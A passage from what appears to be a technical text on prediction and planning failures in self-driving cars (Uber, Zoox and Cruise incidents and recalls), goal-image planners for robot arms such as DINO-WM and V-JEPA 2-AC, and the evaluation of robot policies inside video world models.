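An Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of 18 March 2018 as she was pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, reconstructed the software's predictions in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

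| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the SUV |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left of the SUV |
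| 1.5 | Unknown object | Not moving, partly in the SUV's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane |

The sensors detected the pedestrian more than five seconds before impact. The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and a typical goal for its class. It gave vehicles and bicycles in a traffic lane the goal of travelling along that lane, and it treated unknown objects as stationary. Whenever an object's classification changed, the software ignored the positions recorded under the old one. A single position gives no speed or direction, so each new classification removed the evidence that she was walking across the road.

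The software also did not assign the goal of crossing the road to pedestrians who were away from a crosswalk. It could still have predicted the woman's crossing from her measured movement, but only if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

Uber's test vehicles had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered people crossing away from crosswalks, so a lack of driving data doesn't explain Uber's design choices. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its classification changed and to include crossing the road as a possible goal for any pedestrian.

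### A driver who stopped

On 8 April 2025, an empty Zoox robotaxi hit a car in Las Vegas. Fox Business' *Amazon's Zoox recalls robotaxi for software update after Las Vegas crash* quotes the company's account. The car was quickly approaching the robotaxi's lane, and the software predicted that it would continue. The robotaxi slowed and steered right, but the car stopped in the shoulder lane. The robotaxi then braked hard, too late to avoid it.

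In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), filed with NHTSA for 270 vehicles, Zoox blamed an "inaccurately confident prediction" about cars that creep out of a driveway and then stop. As in the invented driveway example, the software's confidence in one path linked what it observed to what it planned. Zoox didn't explain in the report why the confidence was too high. It described the other driver as yielding to the robotaxi, so the prediction could have been overconfident because it ignored how the driver might react.

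### Why replanning came too late

Replanning helps if a new observation changes the prediction while the vehicle still has room to respond. In San Francisco, the sensors continued to detect the rear of the bus, but the software gave more weight to its prediction for the hidden front. A slightly earlier correction might have prevented the collision. Assuming the bus had stopped by the time of impact and the car was braking at 7 m/s², the car needed only about 1.4 m more to stop.

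In Phoenix, the pickup's angle stayed the same, so a car could observe the pickup correctly each time it replanned and still repeat the same prediction error. The second car ran the same software as the first, so it was no more likely to predict the pickup's motion correctly. A fleet can repeat an error many times before anyone corrects it, much as the networks in an ensemble can share a mistake.

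Uber's software eventually predicted a collision. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it treated the pedestrian as a stationary object and planned to pass on the right, the direction in which the pedestrian was walking. That path was no longer possible 0.3 seconds later.

Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s³. Under these limits, a vehicle travelling at 20 m/s, close to the SUV's speed, needs roughly 42 m to stop, which it would cover in a little over two seconds at that speed. If the software had predicted correctly 2.5 seconds before impact, the SUV would therefore have had just enough room to stop, ignoring any delay in the brakes. But at that moment, the software still predicted that a bicycle would continue along the next lane.

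When the software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, it held back braking for one second to check the hazard and look for another path. Uber had added this delay because false alarms could cause violent manoeuvres. After the delay, the hardest braking the software was allowed to use could no longer prevent the crash, so it sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown. It was not designed to brake hard just to reduce the force of an impact.

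Uber relied on the human operator to intervene, but she was looking down for most of the last six seconds. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety procedures as a contributing factor. Uber had also switched off the SUV's factory-fitted emergency braking because its radar could interfere with Uber's. In Volvo's simulations of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, the factory system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

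The Las Vegas robotaxi also changed its plan after the other driver stopped, but its first manoeuvre had left too little room. Zoox found that this failure occurred only above 40 mph. The recall report doesn't explain the threshold, but braking distance grows with the square of speed, so braking to a stop from 45 mph takes 2.25 times the distance needed from 30 mph. Zoox resumed driverless operation only in areas with maximum speeds below 40 mph while it tested a software fix.

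### Braking for collisions that never came

A more pessimistic planner, which brakes whenever another road user might enter its path, can also cause crashes. On 28 April 2024, a motorcycle travelling between lanes in San Francisco quickly approached a Zoox test vehicle from behind and moved across its lane. According to Zoox, the software wrongly predicted a collision and braked unnecessarily hard, and the motorcycle hit the vehicle from behind. Four days earlier in Las Vegas, another Zoox test vehicle braked too hard for a cyclist beside it, and a motorcycle ran into the vehicle.

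NHTSA analysed hard-braking events reported by Zoox and concluded in *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) that the company's vehicles had contributed to four collisions, three of which injured someone. Zoox had argued that neither of its two named incidents revealed a defect, because such situations were rare and the consequences minor, but it filed a recall in March 2025. The documents don't identify the modelling choice behind the false prediction, but they show that a developer can't judge a fix by counting only the collisions the old software failed to anticipate, because the fix may also make the system brake more often for no reason.

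Other recalls involved different faults. In May 2025, Zoox recalled software that could lose track of a person lying beside a stopped vehicle and then drive off (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037*, 2025). The system's state did not include the person, so even perfect motion prediction would not have helped. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) concerns Waymo cars that set off again while a school bus's red lights were still flashing. In 2026, Waymo recalled software that could drive into standing water (NHTSA, 2026). NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) describes Zoox software that might not respond to heavy smoke.

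### What incident reports leave out

Incident reports describe predictions that led to bad outcomes. A system that tracks 20 road users and updates its predictions ten times a second makes 720,000 predictions an hour. Most of the wrong ones probably cause nothing worse than brief braking, and recall reports omit both these and the correct predictions.

Cruise said that its cars had driven more than a million driverless miles without another collision of this kind, and that simulations showed similar collisions to be extremely unlikely. But its recall report doesn't give the number of times a bus with its front section hidden from view braked close ahead of a Cruise car. From the report alone, the collision rate could be one in 10,000 such encounters, which would suggest a rare fault, or one in five, which would suggest a system that can't handle them.

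The companies also supplied most of the explanations. Manufacturers write the recall reports that NHTSA publishes, and the Cruise and Waymo reports both list the cause of the defect as "not reported". The Tempe investigation was more independent because the NTSB checked the SUV's recorded motion against data from Volvo's control modules, but the record of classifications and predicted paths still came from Uber.

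Uber simulated the Tempe crash with its September 2018 software and reported that this version would have recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. Its engineers already knew how she had moved, so the simulation could show whether they had fixed this failure, but not how the software would handle an unfamiliar one.

Crash rates cover successful trips as well as failures. *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) reports more than 170 million miles driven without a human driver through December 2025, with 82% to 92% fewer crashes than average human drivers in three categories of serious crashes. This is Waymo's own comparison, and it measures the sensors, predictions, planner and brakes together. A car with mediocre predictions can still have a good crash record if its planner leaves enough room for error.

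Zoox compares its calculated safety risk with the performance of its fleet, which has driven 3 million miles. Axios cautions in *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026) that publishing a safety case doesn't prove a robotaxi is safe, because the framework reflects the company's own methodology.

A direct test would compare every prediction with what happened next. For example, about nine in ten of the cars given a 90% chance of pulling out should do so. Companies that train on recorded movements have the data for this test. They would still need separate results for unusual cases, because a few pickups towed at an angle would barely affect an average over millions of ordinary cars.

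## Robot arms that plan toward a goal image

Most agents described so far receive a reward that people wrote for one task. Writing a separate reward for everything a robot arm might do would take a long time. Some researchers instead give the robot a picture of the finished task, such as a cup on a shelf. The robot then searches for actions it predicts will make the scene look like the picture.

### Comparing a predicted scene with the goal

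The planner needs a measure of how close a predicted scene is to the goal. Comparing pixels works badly, because a change in lighting alters nearly every pixel, while a small object in the wrong place alters only a few. *DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) instead compares *encodings*, arrays of numbers that a neural network computes from an image. The network, DINOv2, had already been trained on a large collection of images, and it divides each image into patches and produces a separate encoding for each patch. The team left DINOv2 unchanged and trained only a predictor, which takes recent encodings and actions and outputs the encoding of the next image.

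If z_goal is the encoding of the goal image and ẑ_H is the predicted encoding after H steps, then

cost = ‖ẑ_H − z_goal‖²

This is the squared distance between the two arrays. The planner looks for the action sequence with the lowest cost.

Keeping the encoder fixed prevents it from learning to give every image nearly the same encoding. This can happen when an encoder and a predictor train together only to reduce prediction error, because nearly identical encodings are very easy to predict. *VPFlow* reports this on a simulated task with a cube, where the prediction error fell almost to zero but the agent never reached its goal.

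MuZero's hidden states keep only what helps to predict rewards, values and policies for one task. DINO-WM's encodings were not trained for any particular task, so the same model can plan for many goals, as long as the encodings contain the details that matter. In PushT, a simulated task in which a round pusher moves a T-shaped block to a target position, DINO-WM succeeded in 90% of 50 trials. DreamerV3's model, trained on the same recordings without rewards, succeeded in 30%. A version of DINO-WM that encoded each image as a single array instead of one per patch succeeded in 44%, probably because its encodings did not preserve the block's exact position. With block shapes that were not in the recordings, the full DINO-WM succeeded only 34% of the time.

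### One round of the cross-entropy method

There are far too many action sequences to try them all, so DINO-WM searches with the *cross-entropy method*, as PETS did. It draws random sequences from bell curves, keeps the best ones, and moves the curves towards them.

Suppose a gripper must move 8 cm right and 6 cm down. A plan consists of one sideways move and one downward move. For simplicity, assume that a plan's score is the remaining sideways distance plus the remaining vertical distance, with lower scores being better, and that the model predicts both distances correctly. The planner starts with two curves centred on 0 and draws six plans.

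| Plan | Right (cm) | Down (cm) | Cost | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 5 | 5 | yes |
| B | 6 | 1 | 7 | yes |
| C | −1 | 3 | 12 | yes |
| D | −3 | 2 | 15 | no |
| E | 1 | −4 | 17 | no |
| F | −5 | −1 | 20 | no |

The three best plans move 3 cm right and 3 cm down on average, so the planner centres its new curves there. It sets the width of each curve to the standard deviation of those three plans, which is 2.9 cm sideways and 1.6 cm vertically. This lowers the cost of the central plan from 14 to 8. In the next round, the planner draws six new plans from these curves. After several rounds, the curves usually narrow around a good plan.

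The curves can also narrow around a poor solution. If no early plan comes close to a good solution, the curves may exclude that solution before the planner tries it.

### V-JEPA 2-AC on real arms

In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) used the same approach on real robots. Their encoder first learned from more than a million hours of internet video by predicting the encodings of hidden parts of each clip. Video shows how things move but not which robot action causes which movement, so the team froze the encoder and trained a separate predictor on less than 62 hours of recordings of people remotely controlling a Franka arm, a common research robot. The recordings came from the public Droid dataset and included successes and failures, without labels to tell them apart. The resulting model is called V-JEPA 2-AC, for "action-conditioned".

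An action in this model is a change in the gripper's position, orientation and opening. The planner uses the cross-entropy method and replans after every action. It considers only movements of up to about 13 cm per action, because larger ones were rare in the training data.

The team tested V-JEPA 2-AC on Franka arms in two laboratories that do not appear in Droid, using a single camera and no further training. In all three tests where the arm had to reach a position shown in a goal image, the gripper moved closer with every action and ended less than 4 cm from its target. The robots also picked up objects and put them down elsewhere. The team ran ten trials per task and compared the model with Octo, a policy trained to imitate recorded actions, and with a planner based on Cosmos, a video generator. All three systems did well at reaching, but they differed more clearly at handling objects.

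For picking and placing, the robot received three goal images instead of one. The first showed the gripper holding the object, the second showed the object near its destination, and the third showed the finished task. The planner worked towards the first image for 4 steps, the second for 10 and the third for 4. People had therefore already divided the task into parts, which matters a great deal for planners of this type.

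### Search failures and scoring failures

When a planner fails, its developers can lengthen its search or improve its model. *Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that these remedies suit different failures. In a *search failure*, the planner's cost ranks a plan that works above every plan the planner tried, but the planner never tried the one that works. In a *scoring failure*, the cost ranks some plan the planner tried at least as high as one that works.

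To tell search failures from scoring failures, the team needed tasks with known solutions. They took a short piece of a demonstration and used its last image as the goal, so the demonstrated actions were certain to reach it. When the planner failed, they scored the known solution with the planner's own model. If it scored better than every plan the planner had tried, they counted the failure as a search failure, and otherwise as a scoring failure.

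On 64 PushT tasks used for development, DINO-WM's planner failed 20 times. In 17 of these failures, the known solution had a lower cost than all 900 candidate plans the team had recorded. In one case, its cost was 0.091, while the best candidate's was 0.33. When the team ran all 900 candidates in the simulator, only the other three tasks had a candidate that succeeded. In another environment, where an agent has to go through the only door in a wall, the planner often stayed on the starting side. A path through the door had a lower cost in 19 of 25 failures.

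The result was the opposite on Metaworld, a set of simulated arm tasks such as opening doors and turning taps. The planner failed to put both the object and the gripper in place on 67 of 112 tasks. In every failure, it had evaluated at least one plan whose cost was no higher than the known solution's. In one task, the model predicted that the chosen plan would open a door, but the door stayed half open.

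To find out whether the problem was the distance measure or the predictions, the team recalculated each plan's distance to the goal image from the image the simulator actually produced. They measured how well each version separated successful plans from failed ones by its *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen success ranks ahead of a randomly chosen failure. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The AUROC was 0.94 for actual outcomes and 0.54 for predicted ones. The distance to the goal image was therefore a good measure of success, but the model's errors made it almost useless when it was calculated from predicted images.

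When the team compared successes and failures on the same task, the cost ordered 98% of pairs correctly when computed from real outcomes, but only 25% when computed from predicted ones. A figure below 50% makes sense if the search picked many of the failed plans because the model overrated them, as in the optimizer's curse. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) points out that minimising the distance to a goal does not keep the search near recorded actions, so the search can exploit the model's errors. V-JEPA 2-AC limits the size of each movement, which is a simple safeguard against this.

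### Matching the remedy to the failure

Jia and colleagues tried two ways of using demonstrations that began and ended with the agent in similar positions. In the first, the planner started its search from the demonstrations instead of only from random plans. In the second, the robot carried out the average of the 30 most similar demonstrations without using the model. The table shows how many tasks each method solved with DINO-WM.

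| Environment | Main type of failure | Search started from demonstrations | Average of demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| PushT, 96 tasks | Search | 80 | 44 |
| Wall with a door, 64 tasks | Search | 59 | 3 |
| Metaworld, 168 tasks | Scoring | 100 | 127 |

The ordinary planner solved 62 of the PushT tasks and 39 of the wall tasks. Searching four times as many plans raised the PushT figure to 70. On 108 of the original 112 Metaworld tasks, the larger search found plans with lower predicted costs, but it did so mostly by exploiting more prediction errors, and the number of solved tasks fell from 45 to 43.

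Averaging demonstrations can beat choosing one because it reduces their random scatter. If the demonstrations have a standard deviation of 3 cm and share an error of 1 cm, the expected squared distance from the right movement is 1² + 3² = 10 cm² for a randomly chosen demonstration and 1² + 3²/30 = 1.3 cm² for the average of 30. A model that predicted outcomes well could do better by picking the best demonstration, but on Metaworld the model's choice was only slightly better than random. When it chose among the same 30 demonstrations, it solved 84 of the 168 tasks. Averaging fails at the wall because the demonstrations pass through the door at different times, so their average runs into the wall.

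These environments differ in many ways besides the quality of the model's predictions. The team therefore repeated the PushT experiment with the same tasks and planner, but stored the numbers in DINO-WM's predictor at lower and lower precision. At full precision, scoring failures made up 22% of all failures, and searching from demonstrations solved 86 of 96 new tasks. At 4 bits per number, scoring failures made up 91%, and searching from demonstrations solved 6. Averaging doesn't use the model, so it solved 53 in both cases.

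On Metaworld, most of averaging's extra successes came from placing the gripper correctly, which was also required for success. In those cases, the other method had already moved the object correctly. The team had selected demonstrations partly by the gripper's goal position, and when the selection ignored that position, averaging solved only 13 of the 168 tasks. Jia and colleagues also acknowledge that comparing success rates would have led to the same choice of method, so the test is valuable for explaining failures.

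Running many plans from the same starting state requires a simulator, while a real robot sees one outcome per attempt. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) estimates what a different action would have done in that attempt:

estimated outcome = observed outcome + predicted outcome of the other action − predicted outcome of the action taken

Suppose a model predicts that a gentle push will move a box 10 cm and a harder one 13 cm. The robot tries the gentle push, but the table slopes slightly and the box moves only 7 cm. The method estimates the result of the harder push by adding the predicted difference of 3 cm to the observed 7 cm, which gives 10 cm. In 35% to 69% of simulated cases, the method found an action that would have reached the goal. A planner with a perfect simulator but no knowledge of the observed outcome did so in 14% to 23%. The method assumes that the hidden disturbance changes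 both outcomes by about the same amount. It can fail when an arm suddenly touches something, or when a worn motor delivers only a fraction of each command.

### Prediction error is a poor warning sign

A more accurate model should reduce scoring failures. In *stable-worldmodel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) tested whether failed plans had larger prediction errors than successful ones on PushT, using two models, including LeWorldModel. They ran 256 trials in each of four settings, which ranged from the expert recordings used in training to random movements with altered colours, shapes and sizes. Errors grew as the settings became less familiar, but those of successful and failed plans largely overlapped.

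This looks like another case of objective mismatch. As Jia and colleagues note, an error shared by all the candidate plans doesn't change which plan the agent chooses.

Maes and colleagues conclude that failures come mainly from unfamiliar situations, not from the size of the prediction error. In a related test, changing only the background colour reduced LeWorldModel's success rate from about 51% to 6%. The drop is strong evidence that the planner is fragile, but it doesn't show which part fails, because a new colour affects the encodings of the current and goal images as well as the predictions.

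### Goals beyond the end of the rollout

Jia and colleagues chose Metaworld tasks that the planner could complete within one rollout. The benchmark's usual goals are much farther away. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) measured how far away a goal can be before the planner stops ranking plans reliably.

The researchers took successful demonstrations by an expert program and compared the expert's next five steps with 100 random five-step sequences. A world model predicted the state after each step, and the researchers scored each sequence by how close its closest predicted state came to a goal image from later in the demonstration. They define the *plannable range* as the longest tested distance to the goal image, in steps, at which an average of no more than 10% of the random sequences score better than the expert's.

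With five different encoders, the plannable range was five to ten steps, while the expert needed 16 to 53 steps to complete the tasks. For a model based on V-JEPA 2.1, a later version of the V-JEPA 2 encoder, 0.5% of the random sequences beat the expert's when the target was five steps away, 5% at ten steps, and 33% at twenty. A predictor with 81 times as many parameters predicted more accurately but did not extend the range. The team also tested V-JEPA 2-AC on recordings from a different real robot. It favoured the recorded actions for targets one step away but was close to chance at ten.

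The team then replaced the learned model with the simulator, which predicts perfectly, and scored plans by the true positions of the gripper and the objects. The rollouts still covered five steps. The planner succeeded in 92% of episodes when the targets were five steps ahead but in only 41% when they were twenty steps ahead, and better prediction could not have fixed these failures.

In a small example of this failure, a gripper moves along a line by up to 4 cm per step. It starts at 0, a cup stands at −8 cm, and the goal image shows both the gripper and the cup at +24 cm. The cost is the sum of their distances from that point. Grasping the cup takes no time.

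| Plan | Cost after 5 steps | Cost after 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight to the goal without the cup | 36 | 32 |
| Fetch the cup first | 40 | 0 |

A planner with a five-step rollout moves the gripper straight to the goal, because fetching the cup first means moving away from the goal. Replanning makes this worse, because after one step the gripper is farther from the cup and fetching it scores even lower. DreamerV3 and MBPO compensate for their short rollouts with a learned value function. This planner relies on the distance to the goal image instead, which is misleading whenever the robot must first move away from the goal.

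### The moment of scoring

A planner can choose badly even when a rollout reaches the goal if it scores the rollout at the wrong time step. *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data* (Vesessook and Yang, ICML 2026) studies planners that score a plan by its last predicted state but carry out only the first part before replanning.

Suppose the goal is 20 cm away, the gripper again moves up to 4 cm per step, and the planner predicts ten steps but carries out only the first five before replanning. One plan moves for five steps and then waits, while another waits for five steps and then moves. Both end at the goal, so they get the same score. If the planner picks the second plan, the gripper is still 20 cm away after five steps, and the planner may pick the same plan again.

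Scoring the state after the fifth step would favour the plan that moves at once. In Vesessook and Yang's experiments, scoring the state at the end of the part of the plan that the robot carries out fixed the failures on PushT and TwoRoom, a navigation task. Summing the cost over all steps fixed much of the problem on a broader set of tasks.

Scoring earlier can also bring back the problem with the cup, because after five steps the plan that ignores the cup looks better. Vesessook and Yang found a similar problem when an agent in TwoRoom had to take a path that led away from the goal. With the best of their distance-based and value-based cost functions, the agent succeeded in 26.5% of trials, compared with 79% to 93% with a method that steered it through intermediate points.

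### Longer rollouts, replanning and closer goals

Alrasheed and colleagues compared several remedies on sixteen Meta-World tasks, with 20 episodes each. All the planners used the model based on V-JEPA 2.1.

| Rollout | Observes results and replans | Goal | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | No | Finished task | 23% |
| 5 steps | Yes | Finished task | 30% |
| 30 steps | No | Finished task | 36% |
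| 30 steps, same computation as 5 | Yes | Finished task | 47% |
| 30 steps, six times the computation | Yes | Finished task | 52% |
| 5 steps | Yes | Subgoals 5 steps ahead | 76% |

Replanning after every step added 7 percentage points with five-step rollouts and 16 with thirty-step ones. New observations correct the planner's estimate of where things are, but they don't help it identify worthwhile detours.

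Giving the planner closer goals helped most. In the cup example, an image of the gripper at the cup would lead the planner to fetch the cup even with a short rollout. But the subgoal images in this test came from an expert's solution to the same episode, which a robot facing a new task wouldn't have. Training the predictor still mattered. In a related test with the same kind of subgoals, a planner with an untrained predictor succeeded less than 1% of the time.

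### Why longer rollouts helped although errors accumulate

Several methods in earlier sections worked best with short rollouts, but here the planner did better when it looked 30 steps ahead. The trade-off that Jiang and colleagues described can favour either short or long rollouts. When a five-step rollout can't show whether a plan will succeed, ignoring later results can do more harm than the extra prediction errors of a longer rollout.

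The differences between plans also grow with time. Suppose the gripper's positions under two plans move 1 cm farther apart at every step, while the model's prediction error grows from 2 cm after one step to 6 cm after twenty. The error is twice the difference between the plans after one step, but less than a third of it after twenty. Alrasheed and colleagues found this pattern when they used the model to identify which of 16 action sequences had led to an observed result. It was right 81% of the time after five steps and 98% after twenty, even though it was trained only on five-step rollouts.

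The other 15 sequences were random, which made the test fairly easy. When the alternatives were slight variations of the expert's actions, about a quarter of them scored better than the expert's in a twenty-step rollout. Long rollouts therefore worked better for telling good plans from bad ones than for choosing between similar plans. The safe horizon derived earlier is a worst-case guarantee, so a planner can benefit from looking beyond it.

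Accumulated prediction errors still hurt performance. On eight tasks with targets twenty steps ahead, extending the rollout from five to twenty steps raised the success rate from 17% to 37% with the learned model and from 4% to 55% with the perfect simulator, although the two planners measured distance differently. When the planner received no new images, thirty-step rollouts reduced its success rate at closing a door from 85% to 35%.

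### Letting a policy propose the plans

A trained policy can supply plans worth scoring, so the planner doesn't have to start from random ones. Alrasheed and colleagues used π0, a *vision-language-action model*, meaning a policy that turns camera images and a written instruction directly into robot actions. At each step, π0 proposed eight action sequences. The world model predicted the outcome of the first five steps of each, and the robot began the sequence whose predicted outcome was closest to a subgoal from the expert's solution.

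This raised π0's success rate across the sixteen tasks from 65% to 77% and did not lower it on any task. On the seven tasks where π0 had the most room to improve, evaluating the proposals with the learned model produced 82% of the gain from evaluating them with the simulator. Prediction errors therefore did little harm here, perhaps because the model compared only a few plausible plans and so had fewer chances to overrate a bad one.

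The method depends on the quality of π0's proposals. On four variants of familiar tasks, it raised π0's success rate from 25% to 49%. The ordinary cross-entropy search, which also received subgoals from the expert, succeeded in 99% of episodes on those variants, so limiting the choice to π0's proposals excluded many plans that would have worked. On four tasks with new objects or movements, π0 succeeded 2.5% of the time alone and 6% with the world model, and the ordinary search reached only 10%.

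## Robot policies tested inside video models

The planners in the previous section used a world model to choose a robot's next movement. A world model that generates video can also test a finished policy before it controls a real arm. Tests on a real robot are slow because someone has to reset the scene after every attempt, and some would endanger people or equipment. Testing in a video model is a form of off-policy evaluation, like evaluating sepsis policies from hospital records, but it uses the model's predictions instead of reweighting recorded outcomes.

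### A policy acting on predicted frames

The test starts with an image of a scene and an instruction, such as "put the banana in the bowl". The policy chooses its first actions, and the video model predicts what the robot's cameras would show next. The policy then acts on those predicted frames as if they were real, and the loop continues until time runs out. A person or a *vision-language model*, an AI system that answers questions about images, judges from the video whether the robot completed the task. The share of successful videos is the policy's predicted success rate.

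In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team (2025) tested robot policies inside a modified version of Veo 2, a model that generates video from text. The team trained Veo 2 further on robot recordings to predict video from a starting image and a sequence of robot poses. The modified model generates the views from all four of the robot's cameras together, which helps keep them consistent.

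The team tested eight versions of a policy for a two-armed robot on five tasks. They used 80 pairs of scenes and instructions, varying the objects' positions and rewording the instructions, sometimes with typos or in another language. Each predicted episode lasted eight seconds, and people judged the videos. The team also ran the policies on real robots, and the whole study included more than 1,600 real trials.

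### Measuring agreement with real trials

Two common measures compare predicted success rates with real ones. Take three policies with these invented results:

| Policy | Real success rate | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Q | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| R | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The *Pearson correlation* measures how closely the pairs of rates follow a straight line. If x is a policy's real rate, y is its predicted rate, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages, then

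r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)

A value of 1 means that the points lie exactly on a rising line, and 0 means no linear relationship. Here r is 0.80.

The *mean maximum rank violation* measures how serious the ranking errors are. For each policy, it takes the largest real performance gap between that policy and any other that the predictions rank in the wrong order relative to it. It then averages these gaps over all policies. If the only error among three policies P, Q and R is that the predictions rank Q above P, when P is really better by 0.2, then P and Q each have a violation of 0.2 and R has none. The mean is (0.2 + 0.2 + 0) / 3 ≈ 0.13. A perfect ranking scores 0.

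A model can score perfectly on both measures even if its predicted rates are wrong. If it predicted exactly half of every real rate, the correlation would be 1 and the violation 0.

Both measures also look better when the policies differ widely. With real rates of 0.80, 0.75, 0.10 and 0.05 and predicted rates of 0.60, 0.70, 0.05 and 0.10, the correlation is 0.98 and the violation is only 0.05, yet the model ranks the second-best policy first. Such errors matter because a developer comparing successive versions of one policy often has to choose between versions that perform similarly. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) uses correlation as its main measure of a video evaluator, and *WorldEval* (2025) reports both measures from a study with over 1,000 real trials.

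### What the Veo tests predicted

In familiar scenes, the video model ranked the eight policies accurately, and its predicted success rates correlated strongly and linearly with the real ones, but were lower. A developer could use these results to choose a policy, but not to decide whether it succeeds often enough for a particular job. The real rates are also estimates. For a policy that succeeds half the time, 80 trials give a standard error of about 5.6 percentage points, so even real tests may put two similar policies in the wrong order.

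The team then tested the policies in unfamiliar scenes. An image editor changed the view from the overhead camera, and another version of Veo generated the other three views. The changes included a coloured cloth behind the objects, a small or large soft toy as a distraction, and a new object for the robot to handle. The team recreated these scenes with real objects to check the predictions.

For the policy that had done best in familiar scenes, the model correctly predicted that the toys would affect it least, the cloth more, and the new object most. The rank violation was 0.06 and the correlation 0.86, though these figures are imprecise because they come from so few types of change. The videos suggested why the policy failed. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, it reached for a more familiar banana. The model's comparisons of five policies also agreed well with the real trials, especially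 for the cloth and the toys. All five rarely succeeded with new objects, so they were harder to tell apart there.

Researchers can use the same method to look for dangerous behaviour without putting anyone at risk. In one predicted video, the instruction was "Quick, grab the red block!" and the gripper touched a person's hand. In another, the robot closed a laptop with scissors still lying on it. When the team recreated these scenes with props, the real robot behaved the same way. This confirms that the method can find real hazards, but checking the hazards it found can't show how many it missed.

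The team reports that contact with small objects is still difficult to simulate. In one video, a new object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another object. Errors like this could make a successful attempt look like a failure, which may partly explain the low predicted success rates.

### When unfamiliar actions look successful

An early version of WorldGym, another video-based test, overestimated policy performance in some cases and underestimated it in others. Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025), in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, compared its predictions with results from LIBERO, a simulator for robot-arm tasks. They first tested OpenVLA, a policy whose own attempts were in the video model's training data, and then added random noise to its actions.

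| Test | Success in the simulator | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, spatial tasks | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| OpenVLA, object tasks | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| OpenVLA, goal tasks | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| OpenVLA, long tasks | 0.47 | 0.16 |
| All tasks, noise level 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| All tasks, noise level 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| All tasks, noise level 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.12 |

The model's predicted success rates were too low for the familiar policy and too high for the noisy ones. Quevedo and colleagues point out that the predictions still ranked the four groups of tasks and the three noise levels correctly. But with the four groups weighted equally, OpenVLA without noise averages 0.67 in the simulator and 0.42 in the predictions. A little noise cuts the simulator rate to 0.09, while the predicted rate is 0.50. The predicted rates are too uncertain to say that the noisy policy scored higher, but they clearly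 failed to show that it had stopped working.

In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested world models on altered versions of successful demonstrations. They kept the beginning of each recorded action sequence, then weakened the grip, released the object early or made a similar change. They carried out the altered sequences to see which failed, then gave the same actions to the world models. One model, which gives each action sequence a numerical score, rated 80% of 484 confirmed failures in LIBERO above 0.5, the team's threshold for a predicted success. Its AUROC on these tasks was 0.50, so it distinguished successes from failures no better than chance.

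The training data help explain this. If every recording of a cup shows the gripper closing correctly and the cup rising, a model can fit all of them by predicting that the cup rises, whatever the gripper does. Jiuyi Xu and colleagues prove that, in the simple case where each situation appears with only one action, a predictor that ignores the action can fit the recorded outcomes as well as one that uses it. A model that accurately predicts successful recordings may therefore still ignore actions, though the proof doesn't show that trained models do.

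### Adding failures to the training data

As a remedy, Xu's team continued training the models on the altered sequences, including those that still succeeded. In four training runs, the share of LIBERO failures rated as successes fell from 80% to between 30% and 43%. A second model, tested on 30 failed attempts by a real Franka arm, had predicted a final image closer to success than to failure for 27 of them. After the additional training, it did so for 10. Three people watched predictions of 15 of these failures and judged 8 of the original model's videos successful and none of the retrained model's.

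A model could lower its rate of false successes simply by predicting failure more often. On one group of longer tasks, the LIBERO model rated only 2.5% of failures as successes, but it also rated 99% of successes as failures. On the main group, retraining did help the model distinguish successes from failures, raising its AUROC to 0.74 in the main run, but it also increased the share of successes rated as failures from 31% to 38%.

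The choice of training failures also mattered. The team trained on either 140 failures from altered demonstrations or 140 new failures from a policy's own attempts. Successes scored an average of 0.124 higher than failures after training on the altered demonstrations, but only 0.014 higher after training on the policy's failures. An altered demonstration begins exactly like a successful one, which may make it easier to learn which change caused the failure. However, the two sets also differed in other ways, and the test failures were themselves altered demonstrations. The team did not test whether the retrained models rank policies better.

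Collecting such data requires a robot or simulator to carry out each altered sequence. In *DreamTrue*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) avoided this by judging the predicted videos directly. People can see that a video is wrong without knowing exactly what should have happened, for example when an object rises after the gripper has missed it. The researchers collected human judgements of such defects and trained a vision-language model to recognise them. They then altered recorded actions, had their video model predict the results, and used reinforcement learning to reward it for videos with fewer defects.

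To test DreamTrue as an evaluator, the team ran four policies in a simulator for 240 episodes in total, 96 of which succeeded. DreamTrue and Ctrl-World, an earlier video model, then predicted the results of the same actions, and people judged the videos.

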